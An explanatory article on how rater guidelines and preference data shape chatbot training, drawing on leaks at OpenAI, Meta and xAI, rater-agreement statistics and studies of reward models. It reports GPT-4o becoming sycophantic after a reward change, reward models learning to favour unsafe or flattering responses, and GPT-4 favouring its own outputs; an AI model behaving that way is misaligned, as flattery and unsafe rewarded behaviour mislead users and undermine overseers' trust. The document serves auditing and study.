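*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, describes how contractors rate ChatGPT, using leaked material from instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and real users' prompts. Hundreds of contractors read a prompt, summarize what the user wanted, then rate and critique several ChatGPT responses. The ratings run from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. Reviewers can see entire conversations, which may include personal data that OpenAI's filter has missed.

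One guide calls for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". On its own, "appropriately warm" could lead raters to reward flattery, as in the invented case of the short-story critic. But the Project Lily reviewers also have instructions to discourage sycophancy. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* also lists patronizing tones, overused emojis and "AI-speak" as faults.

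The guides' examples are more informative than their adjectives. Tom's Hardware reports that ChatGPT is allowed to write "I found some information" but should not write "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like." A rater given only the word "warm" might well reward the last phrase as an ordinary expression of sympathy. From the example, the rater learns to mark it down because ChatGPT has not lived through the user's problem.

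All of this agrees with OpenAI's public position. The Model Spec rules out sycophancy and white lies, and a chatbot that claims to have worked as a chef is telling a lie of some kind. The leak adds evidence that the aim reached the people who score answers. Outsiders could not have learned this from the Spec alone, because OpenAI could have published a rule against flattery without ever mentioning it to raters.

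The material is less useful for predicting what any particular model will do. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* points out that it does not identify the model that the ratings will train. The project also appears to cover only part of what OpenAI wants from an answer. The guide includes accurate assistance in its description of an excellent response, but Tom's Hardware reports that reviewers only flag obvious mistakes and don't otherwise grade accuracy. It infers that at least one other team checks facts. Reviewers must also escalate conversations that raise possible safety concerns. If those conversations then leave the ordinary queue, Project Lily's ratings would contain few cases where a safety rule conflicts with helpfulness.

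One reviewer complained that the guidelines kept changing and contradicted themselves. The two retellings differ on whether this happened often or only at times, and neither gives an example of two conflicting instructions. The reviewer may have been describing a serious problem or just normal revisions. An auditor could find out in an afternoon by comparing successive versions of the guides.

OpenAI's reported replies were about privacy. The company explained its filter and, after publication, pointed to a page stating that people may review content to improve its models. Neither 404 Media nor the outlets that relayed its report mention OpenAI objecting to the description of the rating instructions, which makes the description more credible but does not confirm it.

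### Meta's content standards

The best-known leak of this kind is an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Reuters reported on in August 2025. Its more than 200 pages set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist.

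The standards classed romantic or sensual conversation with a child as acceptable, although they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a chatbot to write false claims about a public figure if it added that they were untrue. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also said Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualizes children. If so, the leaked passage on children contradicted Meta's own policy, whereas the Project Lily guides only added detail to OpenAI's.

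An auditor should read these standards as the limit of what was acceptable. According to the document itself, they did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" outputs, and Meta did not tell raters to seek out romantic replies to children. But a permissive limit can still affect the ratings. Suppose a contractor compares a flirtatious reply with a dull one. A prohibition would rule out the flirtatious reply, but the leaked standard allows it, so it may win because it is livelier. The preference data would then reward behavior that the instructions only tolerated.

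Outsiders cannot easily check Meta's claim that the passage was an error. Several departments approved the document, so a typing mistake is unlikely, but a person can sign off on 200 pages without reading every example. The passage is strong evidence that somebody at Meta wrote down this limit and that the company's review process let it through, but weaker evidence that senior staff wanted chatbots to behave that way.

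In September 2025, Business Insider published a later set of guidelines it had obtained, which barred romantic role-play with underage users. The guidelines support Meta's claim that it changed the rule, but they can't show what happened to any ratings contractors had made under the old one.

### Political terms and changing rules

Business Insider reported in February 2025 on documents for the "tutors" who train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The documents told tutors to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Some workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to favor right-wing views. xAI did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

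Little public text was available to compare these instructions with, apart from Musk's stated aim of building a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. xAI could argue that the instructions served this aim by removing a slant that Grok had picked up from its pretraining text. A critic could reply that the instructions named only one side's faults and so would introduce the opposite slant. The wording fits both accounts because "woke ideology" has no agreed meaning, and each tutor had to decide what counted.

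The ratings could help to decide between the two accounts. An auditor could collect pairs of answers in which one leans left or right and the other is neutral. If tutors marked down both kinds of slant about equally often, xAI's account would be more plausible. If left-leaning answers lost 80 percent of the time and right-leaning answers lost 40 percent, the critic's account would be more plausible. The auditor would have to make sure that the slanted answers were otherwise similar in quality, which is difficult with political text.

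Guidelines can also determine whose judgment enters the data, which public specifications rarely cover. Contractors who rated Google's Gemini through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic were once instructed to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. Android Authority, crediting TechCrunch, reported that the rule had changed and that contractors were "not [to] skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", but to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of expertise. A rater without medical training might then score an answer about a rare disease on its tone and layout. Google told TechCrunch that the ratings did not directly affect its algorithms and helped it measure how well its systems were working.

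If Google's reply is correct, the changed rule affected Google's measurements of Gemini more than the behavior Google trained into the model. The same issue applies to the InstructGPT instructions, because the set OpenAI published was for evaluation. An auditor who receives a rater guide should first ask whether the resulting ratings were used in training.

### How much a written instruction weighs

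Even a guide that did govern training data doesn't show how much that data affected the model. GPT-4o is the clearest example. An update on April 25, 2025 made it noticeably more sycophantic, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes as unintended, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users who rate responses this way don't follow a rater guide, so the model would have become more flattering even if OpenAI had kept every guideline the same.

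A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer fits one reward model to two sources of comparisons, each between a flattering answer and an otherwise identical plain one. Trained raters follow a guide against flattery and supply 2,000 comparisons, of which the flattering answer wins 20 percent. Ordinary users supply 8,000, of which it wins 60 percent. The flattering answer then wins

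(0.2 × 2,000 + 0.6 × 8,000) / 10,000 = 52 percent

of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gives it a score advantage of about 0.08. With β at 0.2, reinforcement learning at its optimum would make the flattering answer about one and a half times as likely, relative to the plain one, as it was before. The trained raters did exactly what the guide asked, and the model still moved toward flattery.

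If the developer doubles the number of comparisons from raters to 4,000, the flattering answer wins about 47 percent of the time, so training discourages it. The change happens at roughly 2,700 rater comparisons. The guide is the same in both cases, so the auditor needs to know how many comparisons came from each source. When a developer combines separate reward signals, as OpenAI did, the auditor also needs to know the weight on each signal.

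Outsiders have almost none of these figures for Project Lily. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, a leaked document indicated that some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, whereas Cox describes hundreds in Project Lily. Other projects could have different guides. Raters may also disregard their guide. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that some contractors were fired for using AI to do their work.

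Leaks are also a selected sample of instructions. People who leak documents, and the journalists who report on them, have a reason to choose the most striking material, unlike a developer choosing files for an auditor. Reuters quoted a few passages from more than 200 pages of Meta's standards, and most of the others may have been unremarkable. A leaked passage can prove that an instruction existed at a certain time, but a collection of leaks is weak evidence of how common such instructions are. The absence of a leak also doesn't show that a developer has better guides.

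### Testing a company's explanation

When a leaked instruction looks bad, the company can usually offer an innocent explanation. Meta called its passage an error, and Google said that its ratings had no direct effect on its algorithms. Because guidelines change often, a company could also say that a passage is out of date. Any of these explanations may be true, and if one is, the company should have records consistent with it.

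| Explanation | Records that would test it | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The passage was an error | Edit history, approvals, raters' questions and supervisors' answers | Supervisors told raters to apply the passage |
| The passage is out of date | Dated versions of the guide, dates of the ratings, list of data in each training run | The current model's training included ratings made under the old passage |
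| The ratings did not train the model | List of data sources for fine-tuning, reward models and graders | The ratings appear in one of those sources |

The supervisors' answers may be the most useful records for testing a company's claim that an instruction was an error. Suppose a contractor at Meta had asked in a chat channel whether the passage about children was correct. A reply that it was a mistake would support the company's claim, while a reply that the contractor should follow it would show that the instruction was in force, regardless of who wrote it or why.

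Proof that a company deleted a passage from its guidelines doesn't establish that the passage is out of date, because ratings made under it may still be used for training. If contractors rated 30,000 pairs in May under a rule that the company withdrew in August, a model trained in October could still learn from all of them. Mercor's *Writing great instructions* warns clients that old data can teach a model a policy the developer has since abandoned. It notes that some teams keep a change log at the bottom of the instructions, while others save a separate copy of each version. Mercor pays contractors on Project Lily, according to IBTimes Australia, but its advice to clients doesn't establish that OpenAI keeps such a log.

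If no log exists, an auditor may be able to use the dates on the ratings instead, comparing which answers won in similar pairs rated before and after the supposed change in August. A sudden shift that month would suggest that the old rule had affected the data and that the new one had replaced it. If the results stayed the same, raters may have ignored the old rule, or the company may have deleted it from the guide without telling them.

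## Whether raters follow their guidelines

Guidelines affect a model only through the raters who apply them. A contractor can misread a rule, disagree with it, run out of time or hand the work to a chatbot, and training may then reward responses that don't fit the guidelines. Researchers usually check raters' work by giving several people the same responses and measuring how often they agree. Much of the other evidence comes from contractors.

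### Agreement between raters

InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for such a complex task. In an earlier project on rating summaries, the researchers had agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. A second group of InstructGPT raters, who produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time, so the screening test probably didn't cause the agreement.

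Later studies do not always report higher agreement. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, used 16 raters chosen from 50 candidates and collected four ratings of each pair of responses. Agreement averaged 67 percent and ranged from about 60 to 74 percent across 11 kinds of task.

Percent agreement can mislead because raters sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

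kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agreed no more often than chance would predict from how often each rater used each label. In an invented example, two raters check 100 responses for flattery, first in a batch where flattery is common and then in one where it is rare.

| Batch | Both flag it | Only rater 1 | Only rater 2 | Neither | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
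|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery common | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Flattery rare | 2 | 5 | 5 | 88 | 90% | 87% | 0.23 |

In the second batch each rater flags 7 responses, so chance agreement is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 87 percent. The raters agree on 90 responses, but on only 2 of the 12 that either flagged. A developer could truthfully report 90 percent agreement on a rule that its raters apply almost at random. When raters choose between two responses and each is equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50 percent, so InstructGPT's 72.6 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

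Even a high kappa doesn't show that raters followed the guide. Raters who all enjoy compliments, for example, will agree on flattering responses even if the guide forbids flattery. Suppose each rater independently picks the response that the guide favors with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 72.6 percent fits a q of about 0.84 or 0.16 equally well, and the lower value would mean that raters usually chose against the guide.

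Developers can also raise agreement by cleaning the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 raters. Three to five raters scored each comparison from −3 to 3. The researchers kept the three scores closest together and dropped the comparison if even those were more than 2 points apart. They report a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.89 and credit it partly to removing outliers.

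For example, five raters might have a guide that forbids flattery. Three ignore the guide and score the flattering response 1, 1 and 2, while the other two follow it and score the response −2 and −3. That procedure would discard the scores from the two raters who followed the guide and record a preference of 1 for flattery, based on three scores that look consistent.

*Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for text, images and other media, reports that researchers removed 15 percent of samples because raters could not reach a consensus. It also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, another chance-corrected measure, which works with any number of raters. An auditor who receives a figure like this should ask whether it includes the removed samples.

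### Why raters disagree

Raters can disagree even when they all follow the guidelines. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement. Raters may misunderstand the task, for example by judging the whole conversation when they were told to judge only the model's response. The policy may be ambiguous, like a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't specify whether a history lesson can quote a slur. Or raters may understand the policy but disagree about what is harmful. A majority vote doesn't show which of these caused the disagreement.

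Asking raters to explain each choice is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they decided. Oesterling and colleagues instead inferred each rater's working rules from their labels. They used a language model to compile 483 concepts related to safety, such as ammunition, and marked which concepts appeared in each text. They then fitted a simple model to each rater's "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Such a model could show that one rater marks any text that mentions a weapon as unsafe, while another does so only when the text also explains how to use the weapon.

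In tests on AI raters, these models predicted the labels with more than 80 percent accuracy. The researchers also applied them to human ratings and found that raters had sometimes misread instructions and that demographic groups differed systematically in which safety concerns they prioritized. An auditor could use the same method to compare the rules raters actually apply with the written guide, but would need to know which ratings came from the same person.

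These differences can affect the finished model. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research by Ali and colleagues showing that the demographic makeup of the raters and the way developers handle disagreement can change what a model learns. The firm that supplies the raters may also affect their ratings. In the NVIDIA data, raters from Scale AI tended to call one response clearly better, while raters from Translated more often called it slightly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the firms trained their raters differently, but Translated's raters also worked on different prompts, which may have been easier.

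Individual raters can also be inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often answer without a settled opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters in an analysis of two datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. The inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction, so their mistakes didn't cancel out as random ones mostly would in a large group.

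*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that a rater's judgments also shift with the rater's state. This is hard to test because the datasets available to researchers typically contain the prompt, the responses and the choice. They don't record how long the rater had been working or how much time they had, though contractors have described those conditions.

### What contractors say about the work

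On September 22, 2026, Cox reported on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. All three said the rules for reviewers prohibited using AI, and two said people had lost their work for doing so. One said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work.

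A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described either choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. According to the fuller quotation in IBTimes Australia, the contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating. That may be true of a single saboteur. If honest raters pick the better response 84 percent of the time and 5 raters in 100 always pick the worse one, the better response is still chosen about 80 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its score advantage falls from about 1.7 to 1.4.

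Raters who use AI could do more damage, because their errors may all favor the same kind of response. Wang and colleagues, who also banned AI tools, note that GPT-4 tends to favor its own responses and those of models trained to respond similarly. Suppose honest raters choose a flattering response 40 percent of the time, but a quarter of the raters rely on a chatbot that chooses it 90 percent of the time. The flattering response then wins about 52 percent of comparisons. Agreement among raters could even increase, since people who use the same chatbot will tend to give the same answer.

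The broadest account of working conditions is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Alphabet Workers Union (2025), part of the Communications Workers of America, published with the advocacy group TechEquity. It draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them, conducted between April and July 2025. Only 14 percent said their employer's standards for remaining in good standing were completely clear, while 50 percent called them somewhat unclear and 36 percent very unclear. Of the 69 percent who had to meet estimated times for their tasks, more than half said the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately.

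Several workers explained how time limits affected their judgments. One who rated for the staffing firm Telus said they had five paid minutes to check a video for rule violations, even if the video lasted three hours. Another contractor had to read, grade and comment on an essay in five minutes. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* quotes a freelancer at a different staffing firm whose client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Raters who lose pay for running over have a financial reason to skim, however careful the guide is.

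The survey's headline figure on training is less reliable. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87 percent of workers are "regularly" assigned tasks they lack adequate training for, but this appears to count everyone except the 13 percent who answered "never". Forty-six percent said it happened at least several times a week. A fact checker in Florida also described three or four revisions to instructions in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions caused 75 percent of unusable work.

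Some raters may have used AI because managers told them to. Andrew Lauzon, a union member who rates for Google through GlobalLogic, said in a video interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that workers who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini instead of researching it themselves. If managers gave this instruction only in conversation, an auditor would not find it in the guide.

The interviews and the survey can't establish how common any of this is. The organizers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. The introduction to TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* states that one aim is to support organizations "working to build worker power", an aim that may have attracted people with complaints. The respondents also included search raters, content moderators and technical writers, whose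 work may have little to do with training a chatbot.

Self-selection could have inflated the survey's figures, by an amount that depends on how much more likely dissatisfied workers were to respond. In the survey, 86 percent found the standards at least somewhat unclear. If those workers were three times as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be about 67 percent, still a majority. The same correction would reduce the share who often lacked training from 46 percent to about 22 percent. Nobody knows the real response rates, so these estimates are only illustrations.

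Cox's sources are anonymous, so readers can't question them or check their work, and the contractor who described sabotage may have exaggerated. But the internal documents support the accounts of AI use, since a company is unlikely to write rules for catching a problem it thinks never occurs. An auditor could look for traces in the records, such as essays that a rater graded in 20 seconds.

### Safeguards and their effect

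Developers and staffing firms try to catch careless raters before and after they start work. Candidates for *HREF* had to judge at least 9 of 10 easy pairs correctly. Someone choosing at random would pass about 1 percent of the time. Such a test excludes people who don't try, but it doesn't show whether those who pass can apply a subtle rule or will still be trying a month later.

Developers can detect guessing by mixing test items, with correct answers written in advance, into ordinary work. A rater who starts guessing will soon miss about half of the items with two choices. But a rater who asks a chatbot may do well on the test items, especially if they are easy. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the firm scored raters on quality-control tasks every week but didn't train them for complicated ones.

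OpenAI projects also use second reviewers, and Cox quotes their instructions. Reviewers must not use AI detectors, because "they are not reliable", and should judge the overall pattern of someone's work. Warning signs include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. Reviewers must not tell raters what made them suspicious, since that would help raters hide those signs. This makes sense for catching cheats, but an honest rater who works quickly may never learn what to change.

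Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. In its statement, Mercor did not say how many people it has removed or what happens to the ratings they had already submitted. The number of removals would be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean either widespread cheating or good detection. If the earlier ratings stay in the dataset, removing the rater protects only future data.

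Little published evidence shows how well each safeguard works. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement they report to strict recruitment, quality control and data cleaning, but do not separate the effects of the three. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that technical reports often give partial reasons, or none, for how developers select raters, check their work and combine their judgments.

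### Records to request with the guidelines

An auditor can test compliance directly by randomly sampling 200 past comparisons for which the guide gives a clear answer, judging them without seeing the raters' choices, and then comparing those judgments with the raters' choices. If the raters followed the guide in 80 percent of the sample, the margin of error is about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. The auditor needs dated versions of the guide because the rules change.

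The developer should also supply disagreement rates for each rule and each staffing firm, calculated before the data is cleaned. The individual ratings would be more useful, with raters' names replaced by codes and the time spent included. The auditor could use them to calculate kappa and look for raters who seem to be guessing or copying from a chatbot.

Reviewers' corrections show how they interpreted the guide. If reviewers repeatedly lowered the scores of responses that opened with a compliment, raters had reason to treat "appropriately warm" as stricter than it sounds. The auditor needs to know whether training used the corrected scores or the original ones.

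The rules for discarding ratings matter as much as the ratings that remain, so the auditor should also ask for the discarded ratings, including any from contractors whom the developer or staffing firm removed. The auditor can then recalculate the results with those ratings restored to see whether the rules changed which responses won. If flattering responses lose with every rating included but win in the cleaned data, the preference for flattery came from the developer's choice of what to discard.

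## What statistical analysis finds in preference data and reward models

An auditor who suspects that raters rewarded flattery can label the flattering responses and count how often raters chose them. This works only for a preference the auditor has already thought of. Raters may share other preferences that no guideline mentions and that they couldn't describe. With enough comparisons, statistical methods can find some of these even if the auditor hasn't thought of them.

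### From comparisons to named features

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025, later presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026) describes one such method. It converts each response in a comparison into an embedding, here a list of 1,536 numbers, and subtracts one list from the other. The result contains information about how the responses differ, but a person can't interpret it.

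A sparse autoencoder makes the difference between two responses readable. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input into a new set of numbers and then rebuild the input from them. In a sparse autoencoder, most of the new numbers are zero for any given input. This one has 32 numbers, called features, and uses about four of them for each comparison. Because it must rebuild thousands of differences from so few numbers, each feature comes to represent a difference that recurs, such as bulleted lists in one response and paragraphs in the other. The feature's sign shows which response has more of the trait.

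A language model then reads five pairs with large values of a feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, a second language model reads 300 other pairs and judges which response in each pair fits it better. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these judgments correlate with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed.

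Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to winning:

P(first response wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β·z + γ·l)))

Here z is the value of the feature, l is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the raters' choices. Including word count matters because raters often favor longer responses. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs of comments on short stories, one comment opens with a compliment and the other doesn't.

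| Complimentary response | Pairs | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than its rival | 800 | 560 | 70% |
| Shorter than its rival | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 640 | 64% |

The complimentary response wins 64 percent of the time, but it is also usually longer. If extra length helps a response as much as it hurts its rival, the regression estimates that a complimentary response would win about 55.5 percent of comparisons against a plain one of equal length. Movva and colleagues report such effects as the difference between the two responses' win rates, here 55.5 minus 44.5, or 11 points.

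The regression doesn't prove that raters chose a response because of the compliment, since they could have liked something else that tends to accompany compliments. But as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn to produce a feature that merely correlates with being chosen.

### What the comparisons can measure

The method can identify features that differ between paired responses before anyone has rated the responses. Movva and colleagues call these differences measurable preferences, because raters can only show a preference between responses that differ. If both responses in every pair opened with a compliment, the ratings could not show whether raters liked compliments, whatever their guide said. Expressed preferences are the features that predict which response won.

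Two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, show how much the findings from preference data depend on the source of the responses. Both projects asked raters to start conversations about values. PRISM collected responses from 21 language models, and those responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether they answered at all. Community Alignment had a single model write four responses with "diverse values", and these differed more in substance. For example, one might recommend luxury options and another budget ones. PRISM's ratings can therefore show what raters thought of a model that declined to discuss abortion, but they show much less about how raters judged competing kinds of advice.

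An auditor could use the same analysis to check whether a rule in a rater guide could have affected the model. Project Lily's guide tells reviewers to mark down false claims of human experience, such as having worked as a chef. If almost no pairs of responses differed in whether they made such claims, the ratings would have taught the model very little about the rule.

### Preferences in seven public datasets

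Movva and colleagues applied the full method to seven public datasets. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because embeddings are unlikely to show which answer is right. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much raters valued accuracy. The table lists some of the larger or more surprising effects, after controlling for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
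|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request | −34 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
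| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The largest effect on LMArena, a website where users vote on pairs of chatbot responses, was a dislike of refusals. The refusing response won about 35 percent of the time, 31 points less than the response it was paired with. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values of this feature and found that one model had typically refused a toxic or sexual request while the other had complied. Voters almost always chose the response that complied. They also favored sexual content in pairs where neither model explicitly refused, so annoyance at refusals can't be the whole explanation.

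Raters for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had the opposite preference. Since developers often mix public datasets, a model could train on some comparisons that reward refusing a dangerous request and others that penalize refusing. The datasets also conflict on less serious matters. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on LMArena and Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF.

The sustainability result shows why an auditor should read the comparisons behind a feature. Movva and colleagues conclude that raters were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. In one comparison, the user wanted elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying secondhand to reduce waste. Hostility to environmental concerns seems a less likely explanation, since 75 percent of Community Alignment's raters described themselves as politically center or left. A reward model might still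 learn to give lower scores to any response that mentions sustainability, even when the user asked about it.

An average can also hide a sizable minority. Community Alignment labels each rating with a code for the rater. Using these codes, the researchers estimated that 18 percent of raters preferred paragraphs to lists, even though prose was the least popular feature overall. An auditor who received only the winning responses could not have found this group.

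Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing. The method did not use these explanations, so they offer some independent evidence that the features describe real reasons. In a sample of 5,000 comparisons, 60.4 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the roughly four features active in that comparison. The figure for four randomly chosen inactive features was 33.3 percent, so a fair number of the matches were probably due to chance.

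The features also leave out much of what determined the choices. Movva and colleagues compared predictions based on the features with those of a reward model, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The features achieved 93 percent of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30 percent on HH-RLHF, so an auditor who found nothing objectionable in the HH-RLHF list would have little reason to conclude that the dataset is unobjectionable.

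### Relabeling the refusal votes

To test whether the votes against refusals affected a model, Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons that scored highest on the refusal feature. They trained one reward model on the original votes and others on the altered votes, then tested them all on RewardBench 2, which measures whether reward models score the best response highest.

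The reward model trained on the original votes chose correctly on 8.9 percent of the safety questions. Guessing would have scored 25 percent, so the model had learned to favor unsafe responses. After 1,000 swaps, the score was 46.2 percent. Scores on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

This is stronger evidence than the regression, because only the labels changed. A small part of the dataset had a large effect on what the reward model scored highly. The researchers did not train a chatbot with either reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a chatbot's behavior would have changed. Even the improved reward model got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

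An auditor with a developer's preference data could test any suspicious pattern in a similar way, by swapping or removing the relevant comparisons and retraining the reward model. The reward models in this experiment had 3 billion parameters and trained on four GPUs, which a university laboratory could provide.

### Turning choices back into principles

Anthropic's Constitutional AI asks a language model to choose between responses using written principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with the choices and searches for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices.

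The algorithm shows a language model one comparison at a time, along with the winner, and prompts it to propose principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one at random from each group. A language model then uses each remaining principle to predict the choices in the dataset, and the algorithm ranks the principles by the number of correct predictions minus the number of incorrect ones. The highest-ranked principles form the constitution.

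To test the constitution, the researchers give it to a language model and measure how often the model's choices match the original ones. A high score can be misleading because the model may already share the raters' preferences. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of human preferences, GPT-4o already shared most of them and matched the raters about as well without any principles as with them. The researchers therefore reversed every choice in the dataset. GPT-4o then agreed with only 27 percent of the reversed choices without principles and 66 percent with a constitution derived from 65 other reversed comparisons, so the constitution had added information about the data that GPT-4o lacked.

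The result also depends on which model uses the constitution. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles on the reversed data. An auditor who publishes a list of recovered principles should name the model used to test it and report how well that model did without the list.

### Why different lists can fit the same data

Findeis and colleagues describe a constitution as a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data. In the short-story example, if the complimentary response had been longer in all 1,000 pairs, "choose the response with a compliment" and "choose the longer response" would have selected the same winner every time. No analysis of the raters' choices could then have determined which principle they had followed. The 200 pairs in which the complimentary response was shorter make it possible to distinguish the two.

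Real responses differ in far more than two ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, and nobody would suggest alphabetical order as the reason. But the Bradley–Terry formula treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

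Wojtowicz and colleagues use a language model to supply the common sense. It generates possible reasons for choosing each option, then condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. A separate preference model can use only these dimensions to explain a person's choices. The researchers tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films, each making 20 choices. In predicting choices not used to fit it, the preference model was 8.1 percentage points more accurate for dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate for films than a model limited to the same number of random dimensions.

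Some participants could also read the model's inferences about them and remove any they thought were wrong. This raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points for the dilemmas but did not improve it for films, even though participants in the film experiment preferred the summaries that included their corrections. People can evidently prefer one description of their preferences to another even when it predicts their choices no better. An auditor should therefore test a list of recovered principles on new comparisons rather than rely on raters to confirm that it sounds right.

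This approach has a drawback for auditing because a language model proposes reasons that it associates with sensible choices, and an auditor may be looking for a reward that makes no sense. The researchers also didn't test their method with people who were rating chatbot responses. When they applied it to a collection of such responses, 15 dimensions captured only about 6 percent of the variation, compared with about 15 percent for dilemmas and films.

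Methods that start from the data can find stranger patterns. Movva and colleagues compared the ten strongest features from their method with ten principles from *Inverse Constitutional AI* on each of five datasets. In total, 43 of the 50 features significantly predicted raters' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the LMArena principles covered voters' preference for unsafe responses. But 21 of the principles added information when the researchers combined the two lists, so an auditor has reason to use both methods.

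### Whether the reward model matches the raters

Even an accurate description of the ratings may poorly describe what training rewards, because the reward model can learn something else from them. The best reward models that Movva and colleagues trained on Community Alignment correctly predicted 68.7 percent of held-out choices. Some of the errors were unavoidable because raters disagree.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) scored the responses in five public preference datasets with an existing reward model, which another group had trained on a mixture of such datasets. In four of the five, the reward model gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some of the recorded choices are arbitrary or involve nearly identical responses. The reward model may also favor different qualities from those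 behind the recorded choices, so a disagreement doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

A more direct test changes one feature of a response and leaves the rest alone. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite responses to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the exaggerated versions to remove the exaggeration. Because both versions in each pair had been rewritten, side effects of the rewriting were less likely to favor one of them. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the scores from four reward models.

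The reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of evaluations, compared with about 50 percent expected from random choice. The rate varied by feature. It was only about 15 percent for list formatting, because people liked lists too, but above 50 percent for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance.

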